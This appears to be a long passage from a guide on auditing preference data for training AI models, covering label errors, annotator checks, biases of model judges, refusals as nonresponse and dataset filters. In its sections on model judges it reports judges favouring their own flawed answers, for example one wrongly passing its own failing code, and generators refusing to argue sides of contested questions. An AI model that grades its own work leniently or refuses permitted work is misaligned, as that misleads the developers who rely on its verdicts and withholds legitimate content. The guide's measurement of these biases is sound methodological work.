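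Formatting could also affect which answer people choose. Users of LMArena, a public site where people vote between two models' answers, were 19 points more likely to choose an answer with headings, lists and bold text. If the balanced answers in the invented file set out each position as a bullet point, some of their apparent advantage could come from a preference for bullet points. The auditor can test this by putting both answers in the same format for a few hundred pairs and having people choose again.

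Annotators' choices also depend on context. In the Community Alignment dataset, mentioning sustainability lowered an answer's chance of being chosen by 34 points, even though 75% of the annotators placed themselves on the left or in the centre. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the prompt. A model trained on these labels could still learn to avoid the subject where it is relevant.

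The strongest preference the researchers found on LMArena was against refusals, which were 31 points less likely to win. Many of these refusals were appropriate responses to toxic requests, and the other answer often contained unsafe content. The researchers swapped the chosen and rejected answers in up to 1,000 of the pairs where this feature was strongest, then trained a reward model on the relabeled data. Its accuracy on a set of safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would score 25%), and its other scores stayed within the margin of error.

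The original votes were not necessarily mistakes, since the voters may have recorded exactly what they wanted. Swapping the labels adds error if the target is the judgement of LMArena's users, but removes some if the target is a developer's safety policy. An auditor should record a correction like this as a change in whose judgement the labels represent.

### Finding wrong labels in HH-RLHF

Other errors affect individual records. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, searched for them in HH-RLHF by looking for labels that contradict those of similar prompts. The name refers to the Shapley value, a way of dividing credit among members of a team by averaging what each one adds to every possible subgroup. Calculating it exactly for training data would mean retraining the model an impossible number of times, so they used an approximation:

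1. For each pair, find the 15 pairs with the most similar prompts.
2. Measure the probability that a language model gives to the recorded label, first with no example and then with each of the 15 neighbours as an example.
3. Average the changes and compare the result with the same figure for the neighbours.
4. Flag the pairs at both extremes. At one extreme, the label became much less plausible once the model had seen the neighbours. At the other, the model had found it very implausible from the start.
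5. Show each flagged pair, along with the neighbour that contradicts it most, to a second model that decides whether either label is wrong.

In the training data, the second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, marked 32.4% of about 8,500 flagged records and 14.9% of 1,490 random ones as faulty. In the test data, the figures were 31.5% and 18.4%. Flagged records were therefore roughly twice as likely as random ones to be marked faulty, although about two-thirds of them were not.

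The rate for random records is a less certain estimate of how much of HH-RLHF is wrong. Two other random samples from the training data gave 15.8% and 19.7%. Gemini's verdicts also contain errors, and no one collected new human labels to check them. When Song and colleagues had two more models review the test pairs, all three agreed on only 48% of them. Gemini alone confirmed 191 errors in the test data, at least two models confirmed 118, and all three confirmed 38.

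There is some independent evidence that the flagged labels are unusual. After DPO training on the whole dataset, a model preferred the chosen answer in 71% of clean pairs but only 41% of the pairs with confirmed errors. It had apparently learned the opposite preference from similar prompts. Repairing the training data raised accuracy on the original test set from 68.45% to 68.96%, or about 44 more correct pairs out of 8,535, based on one full training run for each version.

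Because the method compares each record with its neighbours, it can detect a mistake that contradicts similar labels but not one that most annotators share. If nearly all LMArena voters reject refusals of toxic requests, for example, those votes will look consistent. Auditors therefore need both this method, to look for scattered errors, and Movva and colleagues' method, to look for shared ones. They should also have people review at least a sample of what each method flags.

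### A checklist for the human panel

It is cheaper to build checks into the labelling task than to reconstruct people's reliability afterwards. Four are worth including in any panel:

1. Repeated items. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 others in between and preferably in another session. They also say that judging an individual takes 15 to 20 repeats. Someone who labels 100 pairs would see only five to eight at the recommended rate, so a small panel needs a higher one. Even with 20 repeats, a person's agreement rate has a typical error of about 10 points, enough to identify only the least consistent people. Pooling the repeats across the panel gives a much better estimate of e.

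2. Reworded items. Rewrite some prompts and some instructions without changing their meaning, and give each version to a random half of the panel. "Is this response accurate?" and "Is this response accurate and complete?" are not equivalent, because the second adds a requirement. Some loss of agreement is normal. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a drop of about 0.07 among ten experienced annotators who worked from reworded instructions, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

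3. Randomized order. Shuffle the pairs for each person, and shuffle which answer appears first. This does not remove order effects, but it stops them from always favouring the same answer. The annotators in *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) showed no bias toward the first or second answer, but another panel might. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), which had people rate how similar two answers were, combines several checks by repeating pairs in reverse order and including some pairs of identical answers. In a preference task, identical answers would reveal a habit of clicking one side. Some repeats should keep the original order, or the auditor won't be able to tell an order effect from an unstable preference.

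4. Response times. Record the time spent on each pair, and review labels that came too quickly for the person to have read both answers. In surveys, prompts asking people to slow down worked without making them quit, according to Eckman and colleagues. Slow labels aren't necessarily better. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, re-reading was more common among annotators who agreed with each other, but going back and forth between the two answers was more common among those who disagreed. A long time on a contested pair may mean that the person found the choice hard, and deleting those labels would remove the pairs on which people are most divided.

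## Checking labels given by model judges

At a minute per pair, people would need 1,000 hours to label the 60,000 pairs in the invented file. The developer used a model judge instead. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, published the prompts behind their own model labels, which show how a judge works:

1. A script fills a template with the conversation so far, two answers marked A and B, and an instruction on how to compare them.
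2. The template lists the permitted replies. Theirs had five: A or B is much better, A or B is slightly better, or neither is better.
3. The judge assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software rules out everything except the permitted replies and takes the most probable one.
4. The script converts the reply into a chosen and a rejected answer.

Other pipelines ask the judge to write out its reasons first, or to score each answer, as GPT-4 did for UltraFeedback. The judge's instructions may be a single sentence, a rubric that lists criteria or describes each score, or a constitution, which is a longer set of written principles.

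### The rubric as a questionnaire

The template's wording and layout can shift the labels, as they can with a poll question. Scoring an answer from 1 to 5, for example, is in effect a multiple-choice question. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that six judges favoured certain positions in the list of scores. An auditor can expose this bias by rotating the list so that every score appears equally often in every position.

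A single word in a question can also change a model's answer. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes an experiment with maths comparisons that had the same meaning but used "more", "less" or "equal". Models' answers shifted toward whichever word the question contained. To test a judge for this, an auditor could ask it which answer is more balanced and, in a separate run, which is more one-sided, then count the pairs where it picks the same answer both times.

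Pretesting a rubric costs far less with a judge than with people. In the invented file, the judge could relabel all 6,000 contested pairs under each reading of "harmless". If the share of balanced choices barely changes, the vague word had little effect. This test needs no human labels, but it can't show which wording comes closest to what people would choose.

### Order of presentation

Many judges favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare pairs of summaries of 200 Guardian science articles. They showed each pair in both orders and put the article either before or after the summaries. When the judges had to pick a winner, they chose the same position in both orders for 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and where the article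 was. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and article placement, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, mostly favoured the second summary when the article came last and the first summary when it came first. Zarei and colleagues think judges choose by position when they find little difference in quality, which would make labels for close pairs the most vulnerable to this bias.

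The bias also varies with the task. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of conversations with human preference labels, and measured how far the first position's share of wins was from 50%. Claude Opus 4.6 was off by 0.4 points, Claude Haiku 4.5 by 4.1 and the small Qwen 3 8B by 19.2. But in *BayesJudge* (2026), which tested judges on summaries, swapping the order changed Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict on 908 pairs, and on 794 of those it picked whichever summary came second. A good result on one benchmark therefore doesn't replace testing the judge on the file being audited.

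Labelling every pair in both orders shows whether a judge has position bias. Repeating the same order can miss the bias, because a judge that always picks the first answer is perfectly consistent. Qwen 3 8B had a test–retest reliability of 0.992 despite its large position bias. The average share for each position can also miss it, because a judge that favours the first answer in some pairs and the second in others can still average 50%.

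Suppose the judge picks whichever answer is second, in both orders, for 24% of the contested pairs. If the balanced answer came second in half of those pairs, position would not favour either kind of answer, but the labels would be no better than coin flips. If it came second in 70% of them, the share of balanced choices would rise by 0.24 × (0.70 − 0.50), or 4.8 percentage points.

Randomizing the order removes those 4.8 points but leaves the verdicts that are effectively random. Zarei and colleagues reduced these by letting the judge call two summaries equal and having it compare them on each criterion separately. Together, these changes cut disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%, but they leave some pairs without a winner.

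### Length and format

Preferring longer answers can be reasonable, because they often contain more information. It is a mistake when the judge treats length as a sign of quality that the answer lacks. In the same study of summaries, the longer one won 74% of the decided comparisons. After the researchers held every summary to 10% of its article's length, the slightly longer one still won 57%.

On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found almost no preference based on length. The correlation between difference in length and verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, compared with about 0.25 for the summaries before length control. The summaries were close in quality, which may have given length more influence. Norman and colleagues also used only one rubric, and they warn against concluding that the problem is solved.

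In the invented file, balanced answers are probably longer because they set out several positions. The auditor can rewrite a few hundred pairs so that both answers have about the same length and layout, then have the judge choose again. Asking a model to write to a word count is not enough, since the models Zarei and colleagues used came within 10% of the target on only 7% to 60% of first drafts. A program therefore counted the words and returned each draft with the size of the error until the length was right. People should check that the rewritten answers still make the same arguments.

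### Preference for its own answers

Judges may also favour answers that they or related models wrote. One proposed explanation is that such text is more familiar to them. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour text to which they assign a high probability, and a model usually assigns a high probability to its own output.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether model judges favor their own output, using tasks where a program could check the verdicts. In one task, judges decided whether pieces of code passed certain tests. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failing code as failing code from unrelated models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.8 times as likely. GPT-5 was right in 97% of its verdicts overall, so its ratio probably compares two small error rates. On a simpler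 test of instruction-following, most ratios were close to 1. The researchers also tested open-weight models on direct comparisons between answers, and these models showed much stronger self-preference in those comparisons than when they checked one answer against a rubric.

These ratios need a control, because a judge that cannot solve a problem may also be bad at recognizing a wrong solution, whoever wrote it. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) took cases where a judge's own answer was the worse of two and replaced it with an equally bad answer from another model. They counted as self-preference only how much more likely the judge was to vote for its own bad answer than for the replacement. This control removed 89.6% of the self-preference measured in reproductions of four earlier studies, and half of the results lost statistical significance.

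Some of the bias remained, especially in larger models. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters gave its own inferior answers a 22.3% chance of winning, 11.9 percentage points more than it gave other models' equally inferior answers. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) reports that several leading models favour their own answers even though they can tell good answers from bad.

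This bias could directly affect UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 graded some of its own answers against other models'. In the invented file, one generator wrote both answers in every pair, so favouring that generator would not help either answer. But if the generator gives balanced answers by default and wrote one-sided ones only when told to, a related judge may still favour the balanced answers because they are closer to its own usual output. The auditor can test for this by having an unrelated model relabel a sample.

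### Preference leakage

A related problem appears after training, when a developer uses a model judge to evaluate the assistant. The scores can be too high because the judge is related to the model that generated the training data, which Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) call preference leakage. In *Preference Leakage*, they had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts, fine-tuned small "student" models on each set of answers, and had the same three models judge the students.

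Their leakage score measures how much better a student does with its own teacher as judge. If GPT-4o gives its student a 60% win rate and Gemini gives that student 40%, the average is 50% and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. The score averages this excess over both teachers and their students. It ranged from about zero for GPT-4o paired with Llama to 27.9% for GPT-4o paired with Gemini. For one pair of students, the researchers also varied the relation between judge and generator:

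| Relation between judge and generator | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's output | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The judges could not reliably recognize their own students' answers, but a small classifier told the three students apart with 82.4% accuracy. Style seems to explain much of the effect, since rewriting answers to remove stylistic habits cut one score from 17.5% to 9.0%.

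The figures in the table come from supervised fine-tuning. When the related model supplied only preference labels for DPO, the score was 5.2%. A developer who labels pairs with one judge and then tests the assistant with the same judge should therefore expect some inflation, even if another model wrote all the answers. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* that many checks on the data also use models to score or filter examples, which adds those models' biases. The auditor should list every model used for generation, filtering, labelling and testing, and note which are related.

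### How far judges agree with people

Raw agreement can make a judge look better than it is, because two labellers who choose at random will sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The table gives results from Norman and colleagues for some of their judges, all since superseded. JudgeBench tests whether a judge can pick the objectively correct answer.

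| Judge | Raw agreement, MT-Bench | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench | Price per million input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.51 | 0.84 | $2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.49 | 0.88 | $5.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 0.46 | 0.61 | $2.50 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 83.3% | 0.44 | 0.69 | $0.15 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 0.41 | 0.29 | $0.20 |

Chance agreement can't fully explain the gap between the first two columns, although Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to it. With three equally common labels, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. Their raw figure leaves out pairs that people called ties, and disagreement about ties probably accounts for much of the rest of the gap. An auditor should check how a published agreement figure treats ties, since contested pairs are likely to produce many of them.

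Human labels are not a very reliable standard either. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's experiments, 33 students labelled 720 pairs from HH-RLHF, with two students per pair. The two gave the same verdict 59% of the time (kappa 0.40). The researchers also derived labels from language models by checking which answer each model assigned a higher probability, and by how much. These labels agreed moderately with people's on which answer was better, but poorly on how much better it was. Asking the models for a verdict worked less well. None of the models had more than 8 billion parameters, and the probability-based labels matched people's better as models got larger, so the results are weak evidence about today's best judges.

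The weak agreement on strength matters if a developer keeps only pairs with a large difference in score, or gives those pairs more weight. The models also had trouble with different pairs from those people disagreed on, so disagreement between model judges is a poor guide to which pairs people find hard. The result also depends on which people the judges are compared with. *Whose Gold?* (2026) measured judges separately against different groups of annotators and found that the groups often disagreed about individual items.

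### Why more judges do not remove a shared bias

If every judge chooses the balanced answer 7 points too often, so will their average, however many judges vote. Adding judges can reduce only the errors on which they differ, and current judges share a lot of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs with trusted labels. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. The formula for effective sample size applies to judges as well as pairs:

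effective number of judges = n / [1 + (n − 1) × correlation] = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) = 1.4

Ten less accurate open-weight judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Mixing strong and weak judges raised this effective number but did not always improve accuracy. A mixed panel of 11 was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong judges alone.

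In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) also found correlated errors when nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence follows from another. The panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and its majority vote did no better than its best member. When all nine judges agreed, their verdict matched the majority of 100 people in 90.9% of cases. If their errors had been independent, unanimous verdicts would almost never have been wrong.

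Counting each vote as a separate observation also makes results look too certain. Hossain and colleagues drew repeated samples of 100 pairs and tested whether one set of answers was better than another. On one type of question, 28% of the samples gave a significant result only when the test treated all the votes as independent. The auditor should combine the votes on each pair into one observation before testing.

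### Whether personas restore human variety

A developer might tell the judge to answer as different people, such as a retired farmer or a young accountant, to get more varied labels. Suchecki and Florès tested this idea on survey questions in October 2026 and found that the persona determined a model's answer far more than a real person's profile determines that person's answer. As a share of the total variation in people's answers, the variation explained by the profile was 19% for the people themselves, 47% for GPT-5-mini and 62% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models' answers correlated at 0.55 and 0.59 with the answer expected for someone with that profile, but at only 0.26 and 0.28 with the actual person's answer.

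Personas can therefore produce differences between groups while losing most of the differences within them. If 55% of retired farmers preferred the balanced answer, a judge playing a retired farmer might choose it nearly every time. Longer profiles may make this worse, since Suchecki and Florès warn that more detail could make the answers more predictable without better representing the individual.

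Unlike their experiment, a small test in *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) involved comparing answers. On prompts tailored to particular users, model judges with personas agreed with each other about individual qualities of the answers 92% of the time, excluding ties, while people agreed with each other 58% of the time.

D'Ecclesiis and colleagues found that some models simulating survey respondents came close to the spread of real answers on some questions, though the average could still be far off. Other methods use data from real annotators. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) calls demographic prompting fragile and lists alternatives such as fine-tuning a judge on a person's past labels. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains a judge to predict how a group of people would split between two answers. This suits contested questions better than a persona does, because the judge can output "55%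 would choose A" instead of a single verdict.

### What judges do well

Despite these problems, a judge can be the better choice for most of the labels. Judges are consistent. Norman and colleagues found an average test–retest reliability of 0.94 across 16 judges on MT-Bench. Zarei and colleagues found that judges almost never ranked A above B, B above C, and C above A, once verdicts that changed with the order of the answers were set aside.

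They are also cheap. If each comparison takes 1,000 input tokens, labelling all 60,000 pairs in both orders would cost about $600 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $18 with GPT-oss 120B at the prices in the table, plus output.

On some tasks, judges do about as well as people. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), human annotators agreed with each other on 91.6% of labels for features such as genre and completeness, and the judge agreed with their combined verdict on 89.9%. On the more subjective labels, the judge's agreement rate was slightly higher than the annotators', although a combined verdict is easier to match than another individual's. GPT-5's 97% accuracy at checking code is probably higher than most crowd workers could achieve. These tasks have clearer answers than a question about inheritance tax. On that kind of question, a judge's consistency is useful mainly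 because people can measure a stable error on a sample and correct for it.

### Comparing the judge with people on 800 pairs

The auditor draws 800 contested pairs at random, before any filter has removed some of them. For each pair, a member of the target population chooses the answer that would better help someone undecided. The auditor then compares these choices with the judge's original labels:

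| | People chose balanced | People chose one-sided | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge chose balanced | 344 | 128 | 472 (59%) |
| Judge chose one-sided | 72 | 256 | 328 (41%) |
| Total | 416 (52%) | 384 (48%) | 800 |

The judge chose the balanced answer 7 points more often than people did. The two disagreed on 200 pairs, or 25%, which corresponds to a kappa of 0.50. Because both labelled the same pairs, the standard error of the difference depends on how often they disagreed:

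standard error = √[(disagreement − difference²)/n] = √[(0.25 − 0.07²)/800] ≈ 1.8 points

The judge's excess is therefore probably between 3.5 and 10.5 points. If people and the judge had labelled separate samples of 800, the standard error would have been 2.5 points instead of 1.8. The 1.8 assumes that disagreements are independent. If disagreements from the same seed had a correlation of 0.05, the standard error would rise to about 2.0. People's labels are also noisy, which adds to the disagreement and pulls their 52% toward 50%.

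Subtracting 7 points corrects the overall share but not the individual labels. At the same rate of disagreement, a member of the target population would reverse the labels on about 1,500 of the 6,000 contested pairs. The sample is also too small to correct each topic separately. About 200 of the 800 pairs would be on immigration, and the standard error for those alone would be about 3.5 points.

The 7 points combine the effect of the developer's vague instruction with the judge's own errors. To separate them, the auditor can have the judge relabel the 800 pairs using the question that people answered. If the judge's share of balanced choices fell from 59% to 55%, about 4 of the 7 points would come from the wording, and a clearer instruction would remove them. The other 3 would remain, and the auditor could look for their source by swapping the order of the responses, matching their lengths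 and trying an unrelated judge on the same pairs.

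## Accounting for refusals, ties, filters and conversions

All 800 pairs in the comparison with people had two answers and a label. Many contested prompts never got two answers and a label, and the developer later removed many of the pairs from those that did. The auditor should count a loss as nonresponse if the pipeline never produced a usable answer or label, and as processing if the developer removed the pair afterwards. Reducing nonresponse may require a different generator, whereas a developer who kept the removed pairs can fix a bad filter and rerun it.

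### An outcome code for every case

Pollsters have a standard way of recording what happened to everyone they tried to interview. AAPOR's *Standard Definitions* (2023) sorts cases into interviews, non-respondents, cases of unknown eligibility, and ineligible cases. The response rate is the number of complete interviews divided by the number of eligible cases. Its six versions differ in how they count partial interviews and cases of unknown eligibility.

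The same idea works for a synthetic dataset, although this adaptation is an inference. The invented file has 6,000 contested pairs, but the pipeline attempted 10,084 contested prompts:

| Final code | What happened | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | The generator declined to write one of the answers | 1,513 |
| Cut off | An answer reached the length limit before it was finished | 0 |
| Tied | The judge rated neither answer better | 0 |
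| Skipped | The judge returned no usable label | 0 |
| Filtered | The pair had a label, but the developer removed it | 2,571 |
| Answered | The pair reached the final file | 6,000 |

The 50 pairs per seed in the final file are therefore what remained of about 84 prompts. "Altered" is a flag rather than a final code because an altered pair stays in the file. If a script strips stray formatting from 400 of the 6,000 pairs, the auditor should be able to find those 400 and read the originals.

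The final count of cut-off answers is zero because the developer raised the length limit and reran the prompts whose answers were cut off at first. AAPOR distinguishes temporary codes from final ones, and "cut off" was a temporary code here. Rerunning the prompts was worthwhile because a balanced answer that stops halfway may contain only the case for keeping inheritance tax. There are no ties or skips because the software let the judge reply only "A" or "B". With a tie option, the judge might have marked many pairs as equal.

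The rates can change depending on which prompts are eligible. If 400 of the refused prompts were requests for abuse, which the target excludes, the missing share would fall from 15% to 11.5%.

*MAPES* (2026), which presents a method for training a model on several values at once, shows how much of a public dataset filtering can remove before training. It starts from a version of UltraFeedback with one pair per prompt. Of these pairs, 43,080 had complete ratings, an overall preference for the chosen answer and no more than 6,000 tokens. Further steps, including removing pairs in which the chosen answer did not score higher on any of the four qualities, reduced the total to 21,828. The appendix that gives these counts also reports keeping 36,000 of 55,000 pairs under similar rules. A table of outcome codes would show how the two sets of counts are related.

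### The bias from refusals

Refusals bias the share in the same way as missing topics do, so the formula has the same form:

bias = share missing × (mean of answered − mean of missing)

The means here are the shares of pairs in which the target population would choose the balanced answer. Suppose people would choose it in 50.5% of the pairs the generator completed and 60.5% of those it refused to complete. With 15% refused,

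nonresponse bias = 0.15 × (50.5% − 60.5%) = −1.5 points

Coverage error raised the share from 50% to 52%, and refusals lowered it to 50.5%. Because refusals partly offset the other errors, eliminating only refusals would widen the gap in the final file from 12 to 13.5 points.

The auditor can estimate the 60.5% in the same way as for the missing topics, except that another generator has to write the answers. With 400 labels on refused prompts and 400 on completed pairs, the estimated bias would typically be off by about 0.5 points. Without any labels on the refused prompts, the bias could lie anywhere between −7.4 and +7.6 points. The second generator may argue more or less persuasively than the original would have. To check whether this affects people's choices, the auditor can have the second generator write pairs for some prompts that the original completed.

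AAPOR warns that a response rate alone cannot show whether a survey has nonresponse error, or how much. In 2006, Keeter and colleagues compared a survey with a 25% response rate to a more rigorous one with 50%, and found no statistically significant difference in 77 of 84 comparisons. A low refusal rate can still do as much harm as a high one. Refusing 5% of prompts would also produce a bias of −1.5 points if the two means were 30 points apart.

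### Why refusals concentrate on contested questions

Developers train assistants to decline certain requests, many of them on subjects where values conflict. A generator might decline to argue one side of the abortion debate but will compare two phone plans. When GPT-4o played PRISM participants, it omitted topics such as abortion and immigration to the UK, which fits this pattern. Little published evidence exists on how often generators refuse while building a dataset, so the 15% is only an illustration.

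An overall refusal rate can hide a much higher rate on contested questions. If contested questions were a tenth of all prompts and the generator refused 15% of them but only 1% of the rest, the overall rate would be 2.4%. The auditor should calculate the rate for each topic and for each side of the argument, since a generator may argue for keeping inheritance tax but refuse to argue for abolishing it.

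Some refusals may be recorded as ordinary answers. Alpaca's script discarded examples based on the wording of the instruction, so an output that declined to take sides would have stayed in the training data. In a preference dataset, a script could record a refusal as the one-sided answer. The balanced answer would then win almost by default, and the log would show a completed pair. The auditor can look for such cases by searching for common refusal phrases and reading a random sample of the answers recorded as one-sided.

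Refusals are easier to count if the generator has an explicit way to decline. Ha Xuan, Tran-Truong and Le (2026), in *When Audit Quality Fails to Predict Downstream Utility*, instructed their generator to return the single word "ABSTAIN" if it could not produce a good example. A script can count that word reliably, although the generator may still decline in other ways.

### Ties, forced choices and "don't know"

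A judge that must choose A or B will produce a label even when it finds the answers equally good. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) compare this forced choice with asking raters to select every option they consider reasonable. They separate three sources of variation in human ratings: real differences in how people interpret the task, lapses of attention, and how people pick one option when several seem reasonable. Judges may make that pick differently from people.

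This could explain the judge's entire 7-point excess in the invented file. Suppose people and the judge agreed about every pair and rated 28% of the pairs as equally good. If people split their choices evenly on those pairs and the judge chose the balanced answer three times out of four, the judge's overall share of balanced choices would be higher by 0.28 × (0.75 − 0.50), or 7 points. Its labels would still be wrong for the target, but the remedy would be to give the judge a tie option.

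Forced choices can also make an auditor pick the wrong judge. Guerdan and colleagues had five commercial models rate the toxicity of online comments. The judge that looked best under the usual validation method performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several reasonable ratings.

Survey researchers have long disagreed about offering a "don't know" option. Some think it lets people avoid thinking, and others think that forcing an opinion from someone who has none makes the data worse. The limited evidence from labelling is reassuring. Eckman and colleagues describe an experiment in which fewer than 3% of annotators chose "don't know" when they could, and the overall distribution of labels did not change. In another study, annotators marked text as uncertain more often in some genres, and the trained model also performed poorly on those genres. Deleting the uncertain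 labels would therefore have hidden where the task was hard.

Model judges may use a neutral option far more often. *UXBench* (2026) tests whether models can predict users' feedback on an AI assistant's answers. When the options were positive, neutral and negative, accuracy fell, and many models called difficult bad cases neutral. Claude models did so for 38.5% of the cases users had rated bad. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 3%, because predicting a user's reaction is a different task from labelling a tweet, but it suggests that a judge's "neutral" can hide a negative verdict.

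Ties are also common when a judge scores each answer separately. In a check of 30 cases in *UXBench*, the two answers got the same score on a scale of 1 to 4 in 60% of pairs. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that judges' scores cluster near the top of the scale. When judges scored the same answer ten times, at least 20% of the ratings differed from the most common one. A pair that ties in one run may therefore have a winner in the next.

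An explicit verdict of "neither is better" counts as nonresponse if the target statement requires a choice. Two equal scores are a valid response, so dropping the pair counts as processing. The auditor can rerun a few hundred pairs with a tie option and, among those judged ties, check how often the original forced choice favoured the balanced answer.

### How a filter moves the share

The nonresponse formula also works for a filter, with the removed pairs in place of the missing ones. The judge chose the balanced answer in 57.5% of the 8,571 labelled pairs, 7 points above the 50.5% that people would have chosen. (The sample of 800 gave 59% and 52%, which is within chance error.) The developer then dropped every pair whose chosen answer fell below a minimum length, which removed 30% of them. Balanced answers tend to be longer, so the filter mostly spared the pairs in which they had won. They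 were the chosen answer in 62% of the pairs it kept and 47% of those it removed:

processing bias = 0.30 × (62% − 47%) = +4.5 points

The auditor can calculate this figure without human labels, because both shares come from the developer's records. If the developer did not keep the removed pairs, the auditor would have to rerun the pipeline.

A filter can also bring a file closer to the target if it removes wrong labels. The auditor can test this with the 800 pairs that people labelled, since they were drawn before the filter ran. The filter would have removed about 240 of them and kept 560. If people disagreed with the judge on 25% of each group, the filter changed the mix of pairs without making the labels more accurate. A difference of 7 percentage points or more between the two disagreement rates would be hard to attribute to chance.

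Removing duplicates can change the share in the same way. *When Data is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared five open preference datasets and found that one of them, TuluDPO, overlaps substantially with UltraFeedback. Anyone who merges the two without removing duplicates will count many prompts twice. But if two copies of a pair have opposite labels, the rule for choosing which copy to keep also determines which answer the model learns to prefer. The auditor should count these conflicts before the script removes them.

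### Score errors and contamination in UltraFeedback

GPT-4 gave each answer in UltraFeedback an overall score as well as the four separate ratings. Argilla, a company that makes data-annotation software, sorted the dataset by overall score and found answers with a 10, the highest possible, next to a scathing critique. It narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 examples and reported it to the dataset's maintainers. An auditor needs GPT-4's raw replies to tell whether it wrote those 10s, which would make them measurement errors, or a script misread its replies, which would make them processing errors.

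Argilla then trained a model called Notus in the same way as Zephyr, an earlier open model, but with different preference labels. Zephyr's developers had used the overall scores. Argilla used the average of the four ratings, which changed the chosen answer in about half of cases. The 2,000 examples with faulty scores are only about 3% of UltraFeedback's 64,000 prompts, so most of this change must come from using average ratings instead of overall scores.

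The two models nonetheless had similar results. Notus scored 7.30 on MT-Bench and Zephyr 7.34. On AlpacaEval, another test of answer quality, Notus won 91.4% of comparisons and Zephyr 90.6%. Many of the changed labels may have involved answers of similar quality. The tests measured general ability, so they could also have missed a change in the values the models express.

The TruthfulQA prompts in UltraFeedback caused another problem, because developers also use them to test trained models. Argilla learned that the dataset contained these prompts only after training Notus, and warned that the TruthfulQA scores of both Notus and Zephyr were probably inaccurate. Cui and colleagues had checked UltraFeedback for runs of 13 words that matched only three test sets, and they advised other researchers to check it against their own test sets.

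Contamination does not always raise scores. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) reports test prompts in a subset of the synthetic pairs used to train its reward models. Retraining without those pairs did not lower overall performance, and it improved the scores for safety and reasoning. Contamination does not change the 62% in the invented file, but it could spoil a later test of the trained model, so the auditor should check the file for every question planned for that test.

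### Turning scores into pairs

The binarized version of UltraFeedback, which Zephyr's developers used, reduces four scored answers to one pair. According to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), the highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one, and the rejected one is drawn at random from the other three. Repeating the draw would produce a different dataset. The method gives about 61,000 training pairs, compared with the 340,025 that Cui and colleagues made from the same answers. Djuhera and colleagues also found pairs in which both answers had the same score, so the choice between them was arbitrary.

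Combining several ratings into one verdict also involves a value judgement. Suppose a one-sided answer scores 5 for instruction-following, 3 for truthfulness, 3 for honesty and 5 for helpfulness, while a balanced answer scores 3, 5, 5 and 4. The balanced answer wins on the plain average, 4.25 to 4.0. With the same ratings, the one-sided answer wins 4.3 to 4.0 if instruction-following and helpfulness count double.

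*Helpful or Safe?* looked for a trade-off between helpfulness and safety in 500 random pairs from UltraFeedback. Two general-purpose reward models matched the binarized labels on 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs, while a scorer trained on safety data matched them on only 45.2%. This is weak evidence that the labels favour helpfulness over safety. Safety is probably irrelevant to most of the prompts, and if so, a safety scorer would match about half the labels by chance, which is only slightly more than 45.2%. Measuring agreement only on pairs where an answer could do harm would be a better test.

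### Dropping close or disputed pairs

Developers often remove pairs whose two answers have similar scores, or whose label doesn't match a second model's ranking. Djuhera and colleagues checked labels with a reward model called FsfairX. In four of their five datasets, it scored the rejected answer higher in 20% to 30% of pairs. FsfairX was trained partly on UltraFeedback, so its scores are not an independent check of that dataset's labels.

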